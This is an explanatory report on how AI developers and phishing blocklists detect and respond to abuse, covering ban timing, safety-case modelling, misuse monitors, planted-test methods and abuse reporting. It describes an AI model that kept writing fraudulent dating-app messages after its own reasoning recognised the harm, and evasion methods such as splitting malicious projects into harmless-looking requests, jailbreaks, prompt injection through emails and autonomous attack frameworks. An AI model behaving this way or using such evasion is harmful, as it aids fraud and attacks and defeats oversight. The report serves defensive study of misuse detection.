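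Defenders took about nine hours to detect the average phishing site after the first victim arrived. If a developer took that long to notice an attack, the three-hour takeover would have finished long before. In the 34-hour theft, the attackers would have taken about a quarter of the tokens by then, assuming a steady rate. To protect the first victim, a developer needs refusals or automatic blocks that work within minutes.

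A slower ban can still protect later victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so cutting it off on the second day would have disrupted most of the campaign, at least until they found another key. A different criminal group stole an AI company's keys through its testing system, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. A ban halfway through might have spared about half of them an attack.

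Refusal is less dependable when an attacker can divide a job into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the same user split the work into small tasks across separate sessions. A developer may be able to recognise such a project only by looking at many requests together, and by then it has already answered some.

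When a fraud depends on the model every day, a ban helps even if it comes late, though refusal may hardly work at all. The personas in the dating-app scheme sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. Claude had little reason to refuse, since no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few sampled conversations, its reasoning identified the harm, but it continued anyway. Because the studio constantly needed new messages, even a late ban would prevent further harm until the studio switched to another model. The dating apps resemble the 259-day phishing campaign in this respect, although Anthropic doesn't say how long they had been running.

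Influence operations can leave more time to respond, because the operators use the model before they have an audience. Anthropic says it sometimes finds operators while they are still preparing. The French advertising agency's network had little visible audience even after at least 8,913 articles. A ban can prevent nearly all of the harm if it comes before the operation has an audience.

Some users build something that works without the model, such as the surveillance platform in Mali, which makes the timing of a ban critical. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. A ban before the test would have denied them that help. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

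### Treating a ban as lost time

Developers have to decide before release whether their refusals and bans will be good enough. They can do this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting (Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause a large-scale disaster. The novice works alone, has little relevant experience and has less than $30,000 to spend.

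The argument treats safeguards as a delay for people trying to misuse the model. The developer hires testers, known as a red team, to get answers to a set of harmful requests by any method a novice could use. It records how many answers each tester gets and how long they spend getting round the safeguards.

The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time, because constantly banning them would slow the experiment down and make the results erratic. A second team estimates the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that estimate for illegal methods the team can't try, such as using stolen identities.

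The developer then estimates how much the delay reduces the risk. Let p(t) be a novice's chance of success after spending time t on the project. Let Q be the number of harmful requests the novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time lost to safeguards in getting r answers. Clymer and colleagues assume that

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The expected annual harm is

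R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying before they stop. The developer calculates R for a world with the protected assistant and for a world with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

In an invented example, a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. The developer bans the account after every ten answers, and each new account takes four days to obtain. The novice is therefore banned five times before the 60th answer and loses 20 days. Getting around refusals takes another 40 days, so the project now takes 90. If half of all novices would keep going for 30 days but only a tenth would keep going for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 60 answers by 80%.

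Faster bans would help in this example. If the developer banned the account after every five answers, there would be eleven bans and 44 lost days instead of 20. But somebody who needs only one answer will have it before the first ban, however quickly the developer acts. In that case, only refusals add to E(r).

The developer also has to respond when its safeguards get worse. Clymer and colleagues allow it one month, a period they call arbitrary, to fix a problem or restrict access. They simulated what would happen if someone discovered a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the assistant to answer any forbidden request. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because the simulated novices needed a long time to finish their projects, so responding within one month was fast enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone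 cause a disaster within days. They say this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause a disaster, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

They also describe their formula as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The delay a ban causes looks especially hard to estimate. The platform behind the chikungunya request served dozens of researchers, and its operator was back within days of Anthropic's ban. When a reseller or platform replaces banned accounts, each customer may lose only a few hours, or no time at all if the service has spare accounts ready. A test in which every person has to replace their own account would overestimate the delay for those customers.

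### Helping people after the theft

A response that comes too late to prevent a theft may still be in time to limit the damage. Oest and colleagues found that fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the customer visited the phishing page. The fastest took less than an hour, and about 4% took more than two weeks. The passwords of 63.61% of the defrauded customers also turned up in public collections of stolen data, on average about a week after the visit.

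The delay gave the financial company time to act. The researchers reported tens of thousands of visits by recognised customers to the company, which flagged the accounts so that it could keep criminals out or secure accounts they had already entered. This helped people who had visited the site before anyone detected it, for whom a takedown at detection would have come too late. The company has since adopted the system permanently.

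It could only help customers it recognised, and only with their accounts at that company. Some of the phishing pages also asked for identity documents and photographs of the victim's face, which are much harder to replace than a password.

A developer can sometimes do something similar for victims of AI-assisted hacking, because its records may contain the names of the organisations an intruder has broken into. Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates, as well as the authorities and other companies. If a warning arrives soon enough, an organisation can cancel stolen login tokens before anyone uses them. Anthropic doesn't mention warning the people who paid to chat on the dating apps. It saw their conversations but may not have known who they were.

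## Finding abuse

A company can miss most abuse even if it responds quickly to what it catches. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) divides the work of a blocklist into two steps that can fail separately. Discovery means learning that a suspicious address exists, perhaps from a user's report or a scan of incoming email. Detection means correctly deciding that the page is phishing and listing it. The paper measures detection by coverage, the share of discovered sites that the operator lists while the phishing page is still up, and by speed, the time from discovery to listing.

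Coverage in this sense excludes sites that the operator never hears about, so the share of all phishing sites that a defender catches is the share discovered times the coverage.

Suppose criminals put up 1,000 phishing sites that would each last 24 hours. A fast operator discovers 400 of them and lists 240, each an hour after discovery. A slow operator discovers 900 and lists 810, each six hours after discovery. The fast operator can advertise a one-hour response, but it never lists the other 760 sites. If both operators discover sites as soon as they go up, the fast operator's warnings cover 23% of the hours that the sites are live, compared with 61% for the slow operator's.

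Something similar happened in one of the PhishTime experiments. When the researchers reported their test sites only to PayPal, the company that the sites imitated, Google typically listed them in 1 hour 6 minutes, but it listed only 16.2% of them. When they reported sites only to APWG, Google took 2 hours 47 minutes and listed 98.1%. (A fault at PayPal caused part of the difference.)

### Planting harmless phishing sites

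Lists of known phishing sites can't show how many sites everybody missed. Oest, Safaei and colleagues, in *PhishFarm* (2019), solved this by building their own. With PayPal's permission, they put up 2,380 harmless imitations of its website on new domains, reported groups of them to ten anti-phishing organisations, and recorded whether and when browsers showed warnings. Some sites were open to everyone, while the others used cloaking modelled on real phishing kits.

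*Wild Wild Phish*, a set of slides by Doupé, one of the researchers, gives the results for the 1,980 sites in the main experiment of July 2018. At least one browser blocked 49.4% of the plain sites, after a mean of 126 minutes, and 23.0% of the cloaked sites, after a mean of 238 minutes. The experiment also showed that phishing warnings didn't work at all in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox, a fault since fixed.

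The 49.4% figure makes blocklists look worse than they were. The researchers reported each group of sites to only one organisation, so a site could go unblocked because that organisation didn't pass the report on. In PhishTime, they acknowledged that this had mixed up discovery with detection, and they reported most sites to Google, APWG and four other organisations at once. A missing warning would then usually mean that detection had failed.

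They also took more care to imitate current attacks. In January 2019, they tracked 4,393 real PayPal phishing addresses and reported any that the blocklists had missed. Two hours later, 183 were still unlisted. Of these, 96 were never blocklisted and went offline after about 17 hours on average.

The researchers then copied the evasion methods they had seen into 2,862 harmless sites and launched them in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. Each round had 54 sites per variant. Software checked every site in six desktop browsers at least once every ten minutes for a week. To protect the public, the researchers gave the full addresses only to anti-phishing organisations, and the pages discarded anything a visitor typed.

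*Effectively Monitoring the Health of the Anti-phishing Ecosystem* (Geer and Oest) summarises the results for the two largest blocklists. The last row here uses PhishTime's own counts.

| Test sites | Google Safe Browsing | Microsoft SmartScreen |
|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 92.9% listed, in 57 minutes | 93.2%, in 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Basic evasion | 94.2%, in 59 minutes | 100%, in 3 hours 4 minutes |
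| Basic evasion and an indirect link | 84.3%, in 2 hours 43 minutes | 86.6%, in 10 hours 1 minute |
| Newer methods that check for a human visitor | None | 7%, mistaken for malware |

The Opera browser's blocklist was the fastest at listing plain sites, taking 55 minutes on average, but it caught only 60.5% of them. Common evasion methods raised the average delay on Google's list to as much as 2 hours 58 minutes and made sites up to 19% less likely to be listed. Oest and colleagues estimate that even a delay of this size can lead to up to 20% more victims. Blocklists were still much faster than takedown. Over the same period, one major takedown company took a median of 23.6 hours to remove real phishing sites that imitated PayPal.

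### Faults that repeated testing exposed

In May and July 2019, Google and Microsoft listed every plain test site. In September, Google listed 64.8% and Microsoft 61.1%. The researchers confirmed that their reports had arrived, then ran the test again and got the same poor result. They traced much of the drop to PayPal's software, which normally inspects pages reported to PayPal but had stopped visiting most of the test sites. PayPal fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, and coverage recovered in October.

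Tests found nothing wrong with the blocklists in July but showed them performing badly in September, so testing in only one of those months would have missed the decline.

The experiments also found a lasting weakness on phones. Mobile Chrome and Safari warned about only 57.8% of the plain sites, compared with 92.9% on desktop. Mobile Chrome, Safari and Opera never showed a warning for the test sites that opened only on phones. Google acknowledged the gap and began working on it. Opera added new sources of phishing reports, which improved its coverage and removed differences between its desktop and mobile warnings.

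bit.ly, a service that shortens web links, didn't respond to the researchers. It had disabled nearly all of their malicious links in the first round and almost none later. The researchers had switched to a new API key in between, so they may have exposed a weakness in how bit.ly recognised abusive customers, not a general decline.

PhishTime tested only sites that imitated PayPal, and the researchers could report directly to Google but not to Microsoft or Opera, which may have made Google look better. They also sent no phishing emails, so there were no victims to report the sites. The experiments therefore measured what happens after someone reports a site, not how long it takes anyone to notice it.

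Geer and Oest wanted a "non-biased entity" to test blocklists continuously, much as companies test their own security controls. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposed a permanent service to track real phishing sites. For every address that APWG members share, the service would record how long each blocklist took to add it and when the site went offline.

### Google's blocklist and real phishing sites

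Results for real phishing sites look far worse. Only 18.4% of the addresses that Lee and colleagues tracked from APWG ever appeared on Google's list, and those took a median of 5.8 hours and a mean of 4.5 days to appear. About 84% of the listings came after the site was down.

PhishTime counted a site as covered only if it was blocklisted while the phishing page was up. By that rule, Google covered about 3% of the addresses that APWG knew about.

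Most of the gap between 3% and PhishTime's 92.9% probably comes from discovery. Google received a direct report of nearly every plain PhishTime site, but Lee and colleagues note that it isn't a member of APWG and can't access APWG's list. It had to find the sites on that list itself. PhishTime's test sites also stayed up for a full week, which gave Google much more time to detect them than it had with most real sites.

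Lim and colleagues also found that APWG identified phishing domains earlier than every other blocklist they studied, so other lists will usually look slow compared with it. Google did much better than the seven smaller blocklists that Lee and colleagues checked. OpenPhish, the best of those, had about 6% of the addresses. PhishTank had none, even though its volunteers do find phishing sites, which suggests that the lists draw on very different sources.

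The exact delays are uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a median of 4.89 hours for ordinary addresses and 5.73 hours for those that redirect visitors elsewhere. Their median for the two groups combined is higher than both, which is impossible, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The errors look too small to change the broad result.

### How AI developers look for misuse

The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can usually see the conversations, so the difficulty is recognising which of them are misuse.

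Classifiers work best when the content is dangerous no matter who asks for it, as with some questions about viruses. They work less well for ordinary code or text that is harmful only because of how someone uses it. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT for small pieces of code, some of which were "not inherently malicious." The developer kept improving the same code from a handful of accounts, and that pattern would be visible only across many requests.

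Software can also look for such patterns over an account's whole history, or link accounts that seem to belong to the same operation. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a similar automated system for phishing, which starts from one phishing address and searches for the rest of the campaign. The paper reports that the system found 77,391 addresses missing from the researchers' original data, and that 80.5% of these were later flagged by at least one of 90 security scanners.

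Human investigators can compare an account with outside evidence. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators matched tactics a ChatGPT user had described to online activity aimed at dissidents and other critics of China. Leads can also come from journalists, researchers or other AI companies, as in Anthropic's Bangui case.

A monitor that reads each conversation alone can miss a project that the user has split into harmless-looking requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of someone seeking a remote job under a false identity, who asks for ordinary help with a cover letter or an interview question. The paper argues for monitors that track what a user does across conversations.

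Even a complete account history may contain only part of an abuser's project. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several companies' models. Each developer may then see only a few unremarkable requests.

### The accounts Anthropic caught

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic employees, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. Anthropic banned other hacking accounts that year, but the study includes only those for which the company had enough detail about what the users were doing.

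Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added the points because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but hadn't yet attacked anyone. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

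Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The median user got help with 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-resourced, experienced group five years earlier. That range no longer shows that the user knows the techniques, because a model can supply much of the knowledge.

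What users did with the model was more informative. Most wanted help with preparation, and 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Anthropic's scoring weights this activity heavily, so the scoring itself may account for some of the difference.

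The most dangerous user in the study ran a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. This user scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. The attacker stood out by building software around Claude that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack and choose its next steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect long, automated operations like this.

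The share of users with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think users were moving towards more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

The study can't show what share of hackers Anthropic catches, because it includes only people who were caught. This selection could explain part of the weak link between skill and risk. If Anthropic tends to notice people who are either highly skilled or doing something obviously dangerous, the data would mostly leave out unskilled people doing minor harm, and skill and risk would look less closely related than they are. The most skilled users may also be the best at staying hidden.

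### Testing monitors on known misuse

Researchers can measure coverage if they write the misuse themselves and so know where it is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. In some, the user split a harmful project into three to thirteen requests. In others, a malicious instruction came from outside, for example in an email that the agent read. The first group more closely resembles misuse by a customer.

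Each monitor rated how suspicious the conversation was as it went along. Pramod and colleagues set the alarm level so that the monitor flagged no more than 10% of harmless conversations. Under this limit, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split-up projects. In the main comparison, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78%, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

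The researchers also checked whether the first alarm came at a useful time. They defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one conversation, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 or 68 counts as timely, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

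For split-up projects, the first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of cases. In nearly all the other cases the monitors caught, the first alarm came too early. The monitor that read the whole conversation caught the most misuse in the main comparison, but only 17% of its first alarms were on time.

How much early alarms matter depends on what the developer does with them. Pramod and colleagues looked at 21 early alarms and found that they often concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, though only one came before any harmful content appeared. Automatically stopping the agent during these steps would often be premature, but passing the conversation to an investigator might be sensible.

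On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong, but a refused request can still be evidence that the user is attempting misuse.

These results probably overestimate how well monitors would do in practice. A single AI model wrote the agents' replies and the tool results, and another decided where the harm began. The benchmark wasn't designed to test monitors against people trying to evade them. It also gives the monitor a whole project in one conversation, whereas a real user can spread the work over separate sessions, as the Iranian spyware developer did. At the scale of a commercial service, flagging even a few per cent of harmless conversations would overwhelm human reviewers.

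Tests of commercial products have been less encouraging. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that specialised monitoring systems performed poorly on an independent benchmark. General-purpose AI models given simple instructions to watch for misuse did significantly better, although they often answered questions they had themselves flagged as harmful.

### A PhishTime for AI

A benchmark tests a monitor in isolation. Outsiders could test a developer's whole response with the method PhishTime used, planting harmless imitations of misuse on the live service. The developer's management would agree to the test, but the test accounts wouldn't be identified to the staff or software looking for misuse. A tester might run a fake romance scam in which every victim is another tester. The testers would record every refusal, warning and ban, and how long each came after the first request that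 broke the rules.

The main advantage is that the testers would know how much misuse they had planted, so they could calculate coverage directly. The test could be small. If it used 54 imitations, the number of sites in a PhishTime batch, and the developer caught 40, the developer's coverage of that kind of misuse would probably be between 61% and 84%. This is precise enough to reveal a sudden failure like the one in September 2019. Repeating the same test every few months would also show whether a new model or a change to the monitoring software had reduced coverage.

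Testing a developer's monitoring with harmless imitations of misuse would be harder than testing blocklists. A copy of PayPal's login page on a stranger's domain looks like phishing even if nobody ever visits it, but much AI misuse is recognisable only from its context, such as complaints from victims or a tip about who is behind an account. A harmless imitation lacks most of this evidence. If the developer ignored it, the testers might have found a gap in the monitoring, or they might just have written something that didn't deserve a ban.

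Choosing realistic cases would also be difficult. PhishTime could watch criminals' sites and copy the ones that blocklists missed. Outsiders can't see other people's conversations with a model, so they would have to rely largely on cases that developers had already caught and published. A developer would probably do better on those than on misuse it had never recognised. Testers could reduce this bias by including cases that journalists or victims discovered first.

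Some imitations of misuse would themselves be harmful. If a tester asked for help making a virus more dangerous and the safeguards failed, the answer would be as dangerous as one given to a criminal. Testers of the live service should therefore imitate only misuse such as fraud and propaganda, where they can keep the results away from real targets.

The tests would also take up investigators' time. Each round of PhishTime added less than 1% to the number of phishing sites Google was detecting, but a complicated fake operation could occupy a human investigator for days. To limit this, a developer could tell a few managers about the test and have them step in once an investigator has decided what to do. Testers would also have to report weaknesses privately before publishing, as the PhishTime researchers did, to avoid showing criminals what works.

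The idea seems worth trying for fraud, influence operations and some kinds of hacking. A single developer's trend would be more trustworthy than its absolute coverage figure, because any mismatch between the imitations and real misuse would stay roughly constant from one round to the next. Ranking developers by their scores would be risky, since they don't all attract the same kinds of abuse.

There appears to be no published test in which outsiders planted misuse on an AI developer's live service and timed the response. The red-team test in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues comes close, but the hypothetical developer it describes runs the test itself, on safeguards similar to those it plans to release.

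The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built long simulations of fraud and cybercrime that follow the steps a real criminal might take. AISI uses them to measure how much a model helps, but they could also provide scripts for testing how soon the model's developer would notice the misuse.

A closer precedent is a 2024 experiment on X, cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images and timed the platform's response. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual sexual content, but it acted quickly on copyright complaints. The experiment measured how X handled reports, whereas a PhishTime for AI would also measure whether the developer noticed unreported abuse.

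Independent auditors could run the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of leading AI companies that would cover intentional misuse, including fraud, cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation. An auditor with confidential access to a developer's records could choose more realistic cases than someone without that access, and check whether an apparent failure came from the monitoring software, a backlog of alerts or a reasonable decision not to act.

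## What makes an abuse report get acted on

An abuse report is a message from an outsider telling a company that someone is using its service to cause harm. It should say what happened and where, with evidence, and it has to reach someone who can act and is willing to listen to the sender. A report can fail on any of these points even when the abuse is real. Cloudflare's *Abuse Reports*, a technical guide to its reporting system, lists 13 reasons the company may turn a report down. Some concern the website, such as when Cloudflare finds no abuse there, and others concern the report, which may be incomplete, in the wrong category, missing a direct link, or about a site that doesn't use Cloudflare.

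### Evidence

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether the level of detail in a notice affects how quickly websites that spread malware are cleaned up. They used two months of public reports to StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malware. Within a day, 32% of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those that received none. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well as sending nothing, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

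In the study, 45% of sites were cleaned up without a notice, and detailed notices raised that by about 17 percentage points. A reporter who took credit for every cleanup would therefore greatly overstate the effect of reporting.

Oest and colleagues compared two ways of reporting phishing to Google in the last round of PhishTime, in December 2019. They put up 108 harmless imitations of PayPal that showed the login page only to visitors with American internet addresses. They reported 54 through Google's ordinary form, which accepted only the page's address, and 54 through a Chrome extension that also sent a screenshot, the page's source code, any redirects and some technical details of the visit. Google blocklisted 11 of the sites reported by address alone (20.4%) and 49 of those reported with the additional evidence (90.7%).

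Within five hours, Google had listed as many of the sites reported with evidence as it ever listed of those reported by address alone, and it went on to list many more. Those later listings raise the median delay for reports with evidence to 10 hours 13 minutes, against 38 minutes for the others, because each median covers only the sites that Google eventually listed. Reports with only an address brought a burst of visits from automated scanners and then almost none, while reports with evidence brought visits over a much longer period, and the cloaking turned away far fewer of those visits.

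Scanners loaded half of the sites reported by address alone, but Google listed only a fifth, so getting past the cloaking wasn't always enough. The gap between these reports and those sent through the extension is far too large to be chance. However, the extension was a separate channel, and Google may have treated its reports differently for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Oest and colleagues also ran this test only once, with one blocklist and one kind of cloaking.

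### The sender's name

Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, varied who sent an abuse report while keeping its content the same. They studied 486 websites hacked by Asprox, a criminal network that spread malware and scams, during two of its campaigns between December 2014 and February 2015. They left 246 sites unreported for comparison and sent a detailed report about each of the others to both the host and the site's owner. The sender, chosen at random, was an individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware.

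| Sender | Clean after 16 days, first campaign | Clean after 16 days, second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | 26% |
| Individual | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

Reporting clearly helped, but the differences between the three senders were small enough to be chance. With both campaigns combined, about 55% of the sites reported by the individual and 57% of those reported by StopBadware were clean after 16 days. Each group had only about 80 sites, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 15 points.

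The experiment also tested only the effect of the sender's name. None of the three addresses had a history of sending accurate reports, and none of the messages threatened consequences. Çetin and colleagues stress that they are not claiming reputation is irrelevant, since many hosts work with reporters they have learned to trust.

Cleanup rates fell in every group in the second campaign. By then, the malicious page usually showed an error message to anyone who opened it without the exact link from the scam email. Çetin and colleagues think hosts found these infections harder to confirm, which fits the PhishTime result. Hosts may also have considered the infections less urgent, because Asprox had moved from malware to advertising fraud.

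Advice on removing the malware made only a limited difference. Each report linked to a page of instructions, which few recipients opened. Seven of the 13 hosts known to have opened it (54%) cleaned the site within three days, compared with 29% of the other hosts, but the difference over the full 16 days was not statistically significant. Site owners who read the instructions also did no better than those who didn't.

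### One hosting company's records

Outsiders can usually see only whether a site goes offline, not what the host did with the report. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines some of the internal records of a hosting company that had a reputation for tolerating abuse. Dutch investigators, who had raided the company in 2020, gave the researchers supervised access to these records, which contained 1.3 million abuse reports from 9,594 senders over nine years.

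The researchers found that the company notified the responsible customer in response to only 2.6% of reports, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints, which made up three-quarters of the total. A notification doesn't mean that anyone removed anything. The researchers also gave the company the benefit of the doubt, for instance by counting one notification as the response to many reports about the same machine.

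| Subject of the report | Reports | Customer notified | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Control of hacked machines, and attacks that flood a site with traffic | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Scanning for weak machines, and spam comments | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
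| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |

Industry guidelines give malware and phishing a higher priority than spam, but this company notified customers about spam more than twice as often. This is mostly because of Spamhaus, which runs a blocklist of machines that send spam. If a host ignores a listing, Spamhaus can extend it to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the host's entire network. An extended listing once left thousands of the company's customers unable to send email. The company notified customers about 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports and 84% of its reports about machines that control hacked computers. The only other spam reporter to get a comparable response was a network operator that the company relied on for its connections.

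Careful reporting seems to have helped too. The company notified customers about 72% of phishing reports from Netcraft and 54% of those from PhishLabs, another takedown company. Both check their reports thoroughly and supply details, and Netcraft keeps watching the page until it is gone. By contrast, Fail2Ban, a program that can send a complaint automatically after repeated failed logins, produced at least 57,562 reports that rarely led to anything. Another automated system sent the same complaint every 15 seconds.

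The company ignored some kinds of abuse reports even when they came from a trusted sender. One of its mailboxes had a folder for ignoring Netcraft's reports of fake shops, and the folder held 2,653 emails.

The copyright complaints are the clearest evidence that staff's response depended on who complained. Cloudflare forwarded more than 30,000 of them to the company. Staff followed up those from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation, telling customers that "we cannot afford problems with these people," but ignored others that also came through Cloudflare.

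This is compatible with the experiment with three senders. A host could infer little from StopBadware's name about what would happen if it ignored the report, whereas Spamhaus and BREIN could cause trouble for the company. Netcraft had no such power over the company, as far as the records show, but it had a history of careful reports. Nobody assigned these senders at random, so the study can't separate the effects of evidence, track record and pressure. It also covers only one disreputable company, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary hosts.

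The reporting channel may matter as well. The company set up a website for requests to remove child sexual abuse material, and it promptly notified customers about 94% of the reports filed there. Over the full nine years, it notified customers about only 16% of reports from Britain's hotline and 24% of those from the Dutch one. The website was introduced while the Dutch government was pressing hosts to act, so it can't explain the whole difference. CyberTip, a Canadian hotline, never used the website and kept sending emails, despite more than 38,000 automatic replies asking it to switch.

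### Getting the report to the right company

*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri et al., 2017) explains that reporters often bypass the owner of a website or machine because the owner may be unreachable, lack the skill to fix the problem, or be the criminal. If the host is the problem, reporters can go to the company that supplies its network connection. For an infected home computer, they go to the internet provider, which can identify the customer who was using the IP address.

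Finding a working address can be difficult. In the Asprox experiment, 173 of the 240 emails to site owners bounced, mostly because the owner had never set up the standard address for abuse reports, while only one email to a host bounced. Owners can respond well if the message gets through. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li et al., 2016) found that contacting the owners of hacked sites directly made cleanup over 50% more likely and shortened infections by at least 62%.

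Cloudflare forwards complaints to both the host and the site's operator. This works well when the site has been hacked, but when a criminal runs the site, it warns them. For some kinds of complaint, people can ask Cloudflare not to tell the operator. The reporter's privacy is also at risk, because the record Cloudflare makes available to a reported customer has optional fields for the reporter's name, email address and phone number.

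Passing reports along can also hide a problem. From 2015, the Dutch host told customers who streamed copyrighted material to put a takedown form on their own websites. Complaints then went straight to those customers, and the number reaching the host dropped sharply, which doesn't show that piracy fell. Resellers caused a similar problem because they stood between the host and the actual user. One told the host, "we are resellers, we can't control every client."

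### Automatic sorting and false reports

A large company can't have a person read every report carefully. Cloudflare (2025) describes a system that opens each reported address and records what the page loads. The system checks the page for signs of phishing and compares its technical details with lists of known threats. It then recommends a decision using rules based on how staff handled similar reports, and staff review the unclear results.

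In the first half of 2024, automation settled 37% of phishing reports, and Cloudflare took a median of 3.4 days to act on phishing pages that it hosted. In the second half, after the new system arrived, automation settled 78% of reports and the median fell to under an hour. The medians cover only hosted pages, which are a small minority of the cases reported to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare doesn't give an error rate. The system also has to receive the phishing page to recognise it, so cloaking could defeat it as it defeated the bare reports in PhishTime.

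Some reports are wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues mention copyright holders who sent takedown requests to printers. Cloudflare says people also try to misuse its reporting process against legitimate sites, so its rules have to account for this.

Çetin and colleagues describe an independent experiment in which researchers set up websites with 22 hosting companies, hacked the sites, and then reported them. About half of the companies took action. The researchers also sent false complaints, and three companies acted on those without any real evidence. A host that acts on every report will remove more phishing pages, but it also gives anyone with a grudge an easy way to take down a website.

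Asking for evidence should help. Oest and colleagues suggest that a company could compare the evidence in related reports and look for anomalies, since a web address alone gives it little to check. But screenshots are easy to forge, so the company should use them to decide where to look and what to expect there, and then check for itself.

### Who can report AI misuse

Someone who reports a phishing message can include the link, and the company that receives the report can open the page. A victim of fraud carried out with an AI model's help has only the messages, and usually doesn't know which model wrote them, if any did. The developer may have the conversation that produced the messages but not know that anyone was harmed. Somebody has to connect the victim's messages with that conversation to recognise the fraud.

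The easiest reporting tools don't help fraud victims. Anthropic and OpenAI let people flag an answer inside their chat apps, which shows the developer exactly which conversation to look at. But when someone uses a chat app to commit fraud, only the fraudster can flag the conversation. An outsider has to use a general channel, such as Anthropic's email address for safety reports or OpenAI's web form. Anyone can write to an email address, but it doesn't tell a victim what to include.

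Victims of AI misuse also can't easily tell whether a report worked. Someone who reports a phishing site can check the next day whether it is still up, but someone who reports an AI account can't see whether the developer has closed it unless the developer tells them. Cloudflare's system shows the sender whether it has accepted or denied a report and can give a reason for a denial. AI developers could do something similar, so that people could at least correct an incomplete report or send it elsewhere.

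The Dutch records suggest that victims may do better to report through an organisation that handles many cases, such as a bank, a fraud hotline or the platform where the contact happened. Such an organisation can notice that twenty people received the same story, check the details, and build a track record with the developer. Journalists and researchers can do this too, as All Eyes on Wagner did.

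Companies that build apps on a model should be another important source of abuse reports. Users will normally complain to the company whose app they used, since they know the app's name, and only that company can connect the complaint to a particular request to the model. OpenAI's safety guidance for developers recommends that apps give people an easy way to report problems and send a scrambled user identifier with each request, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one user without learning who that is.

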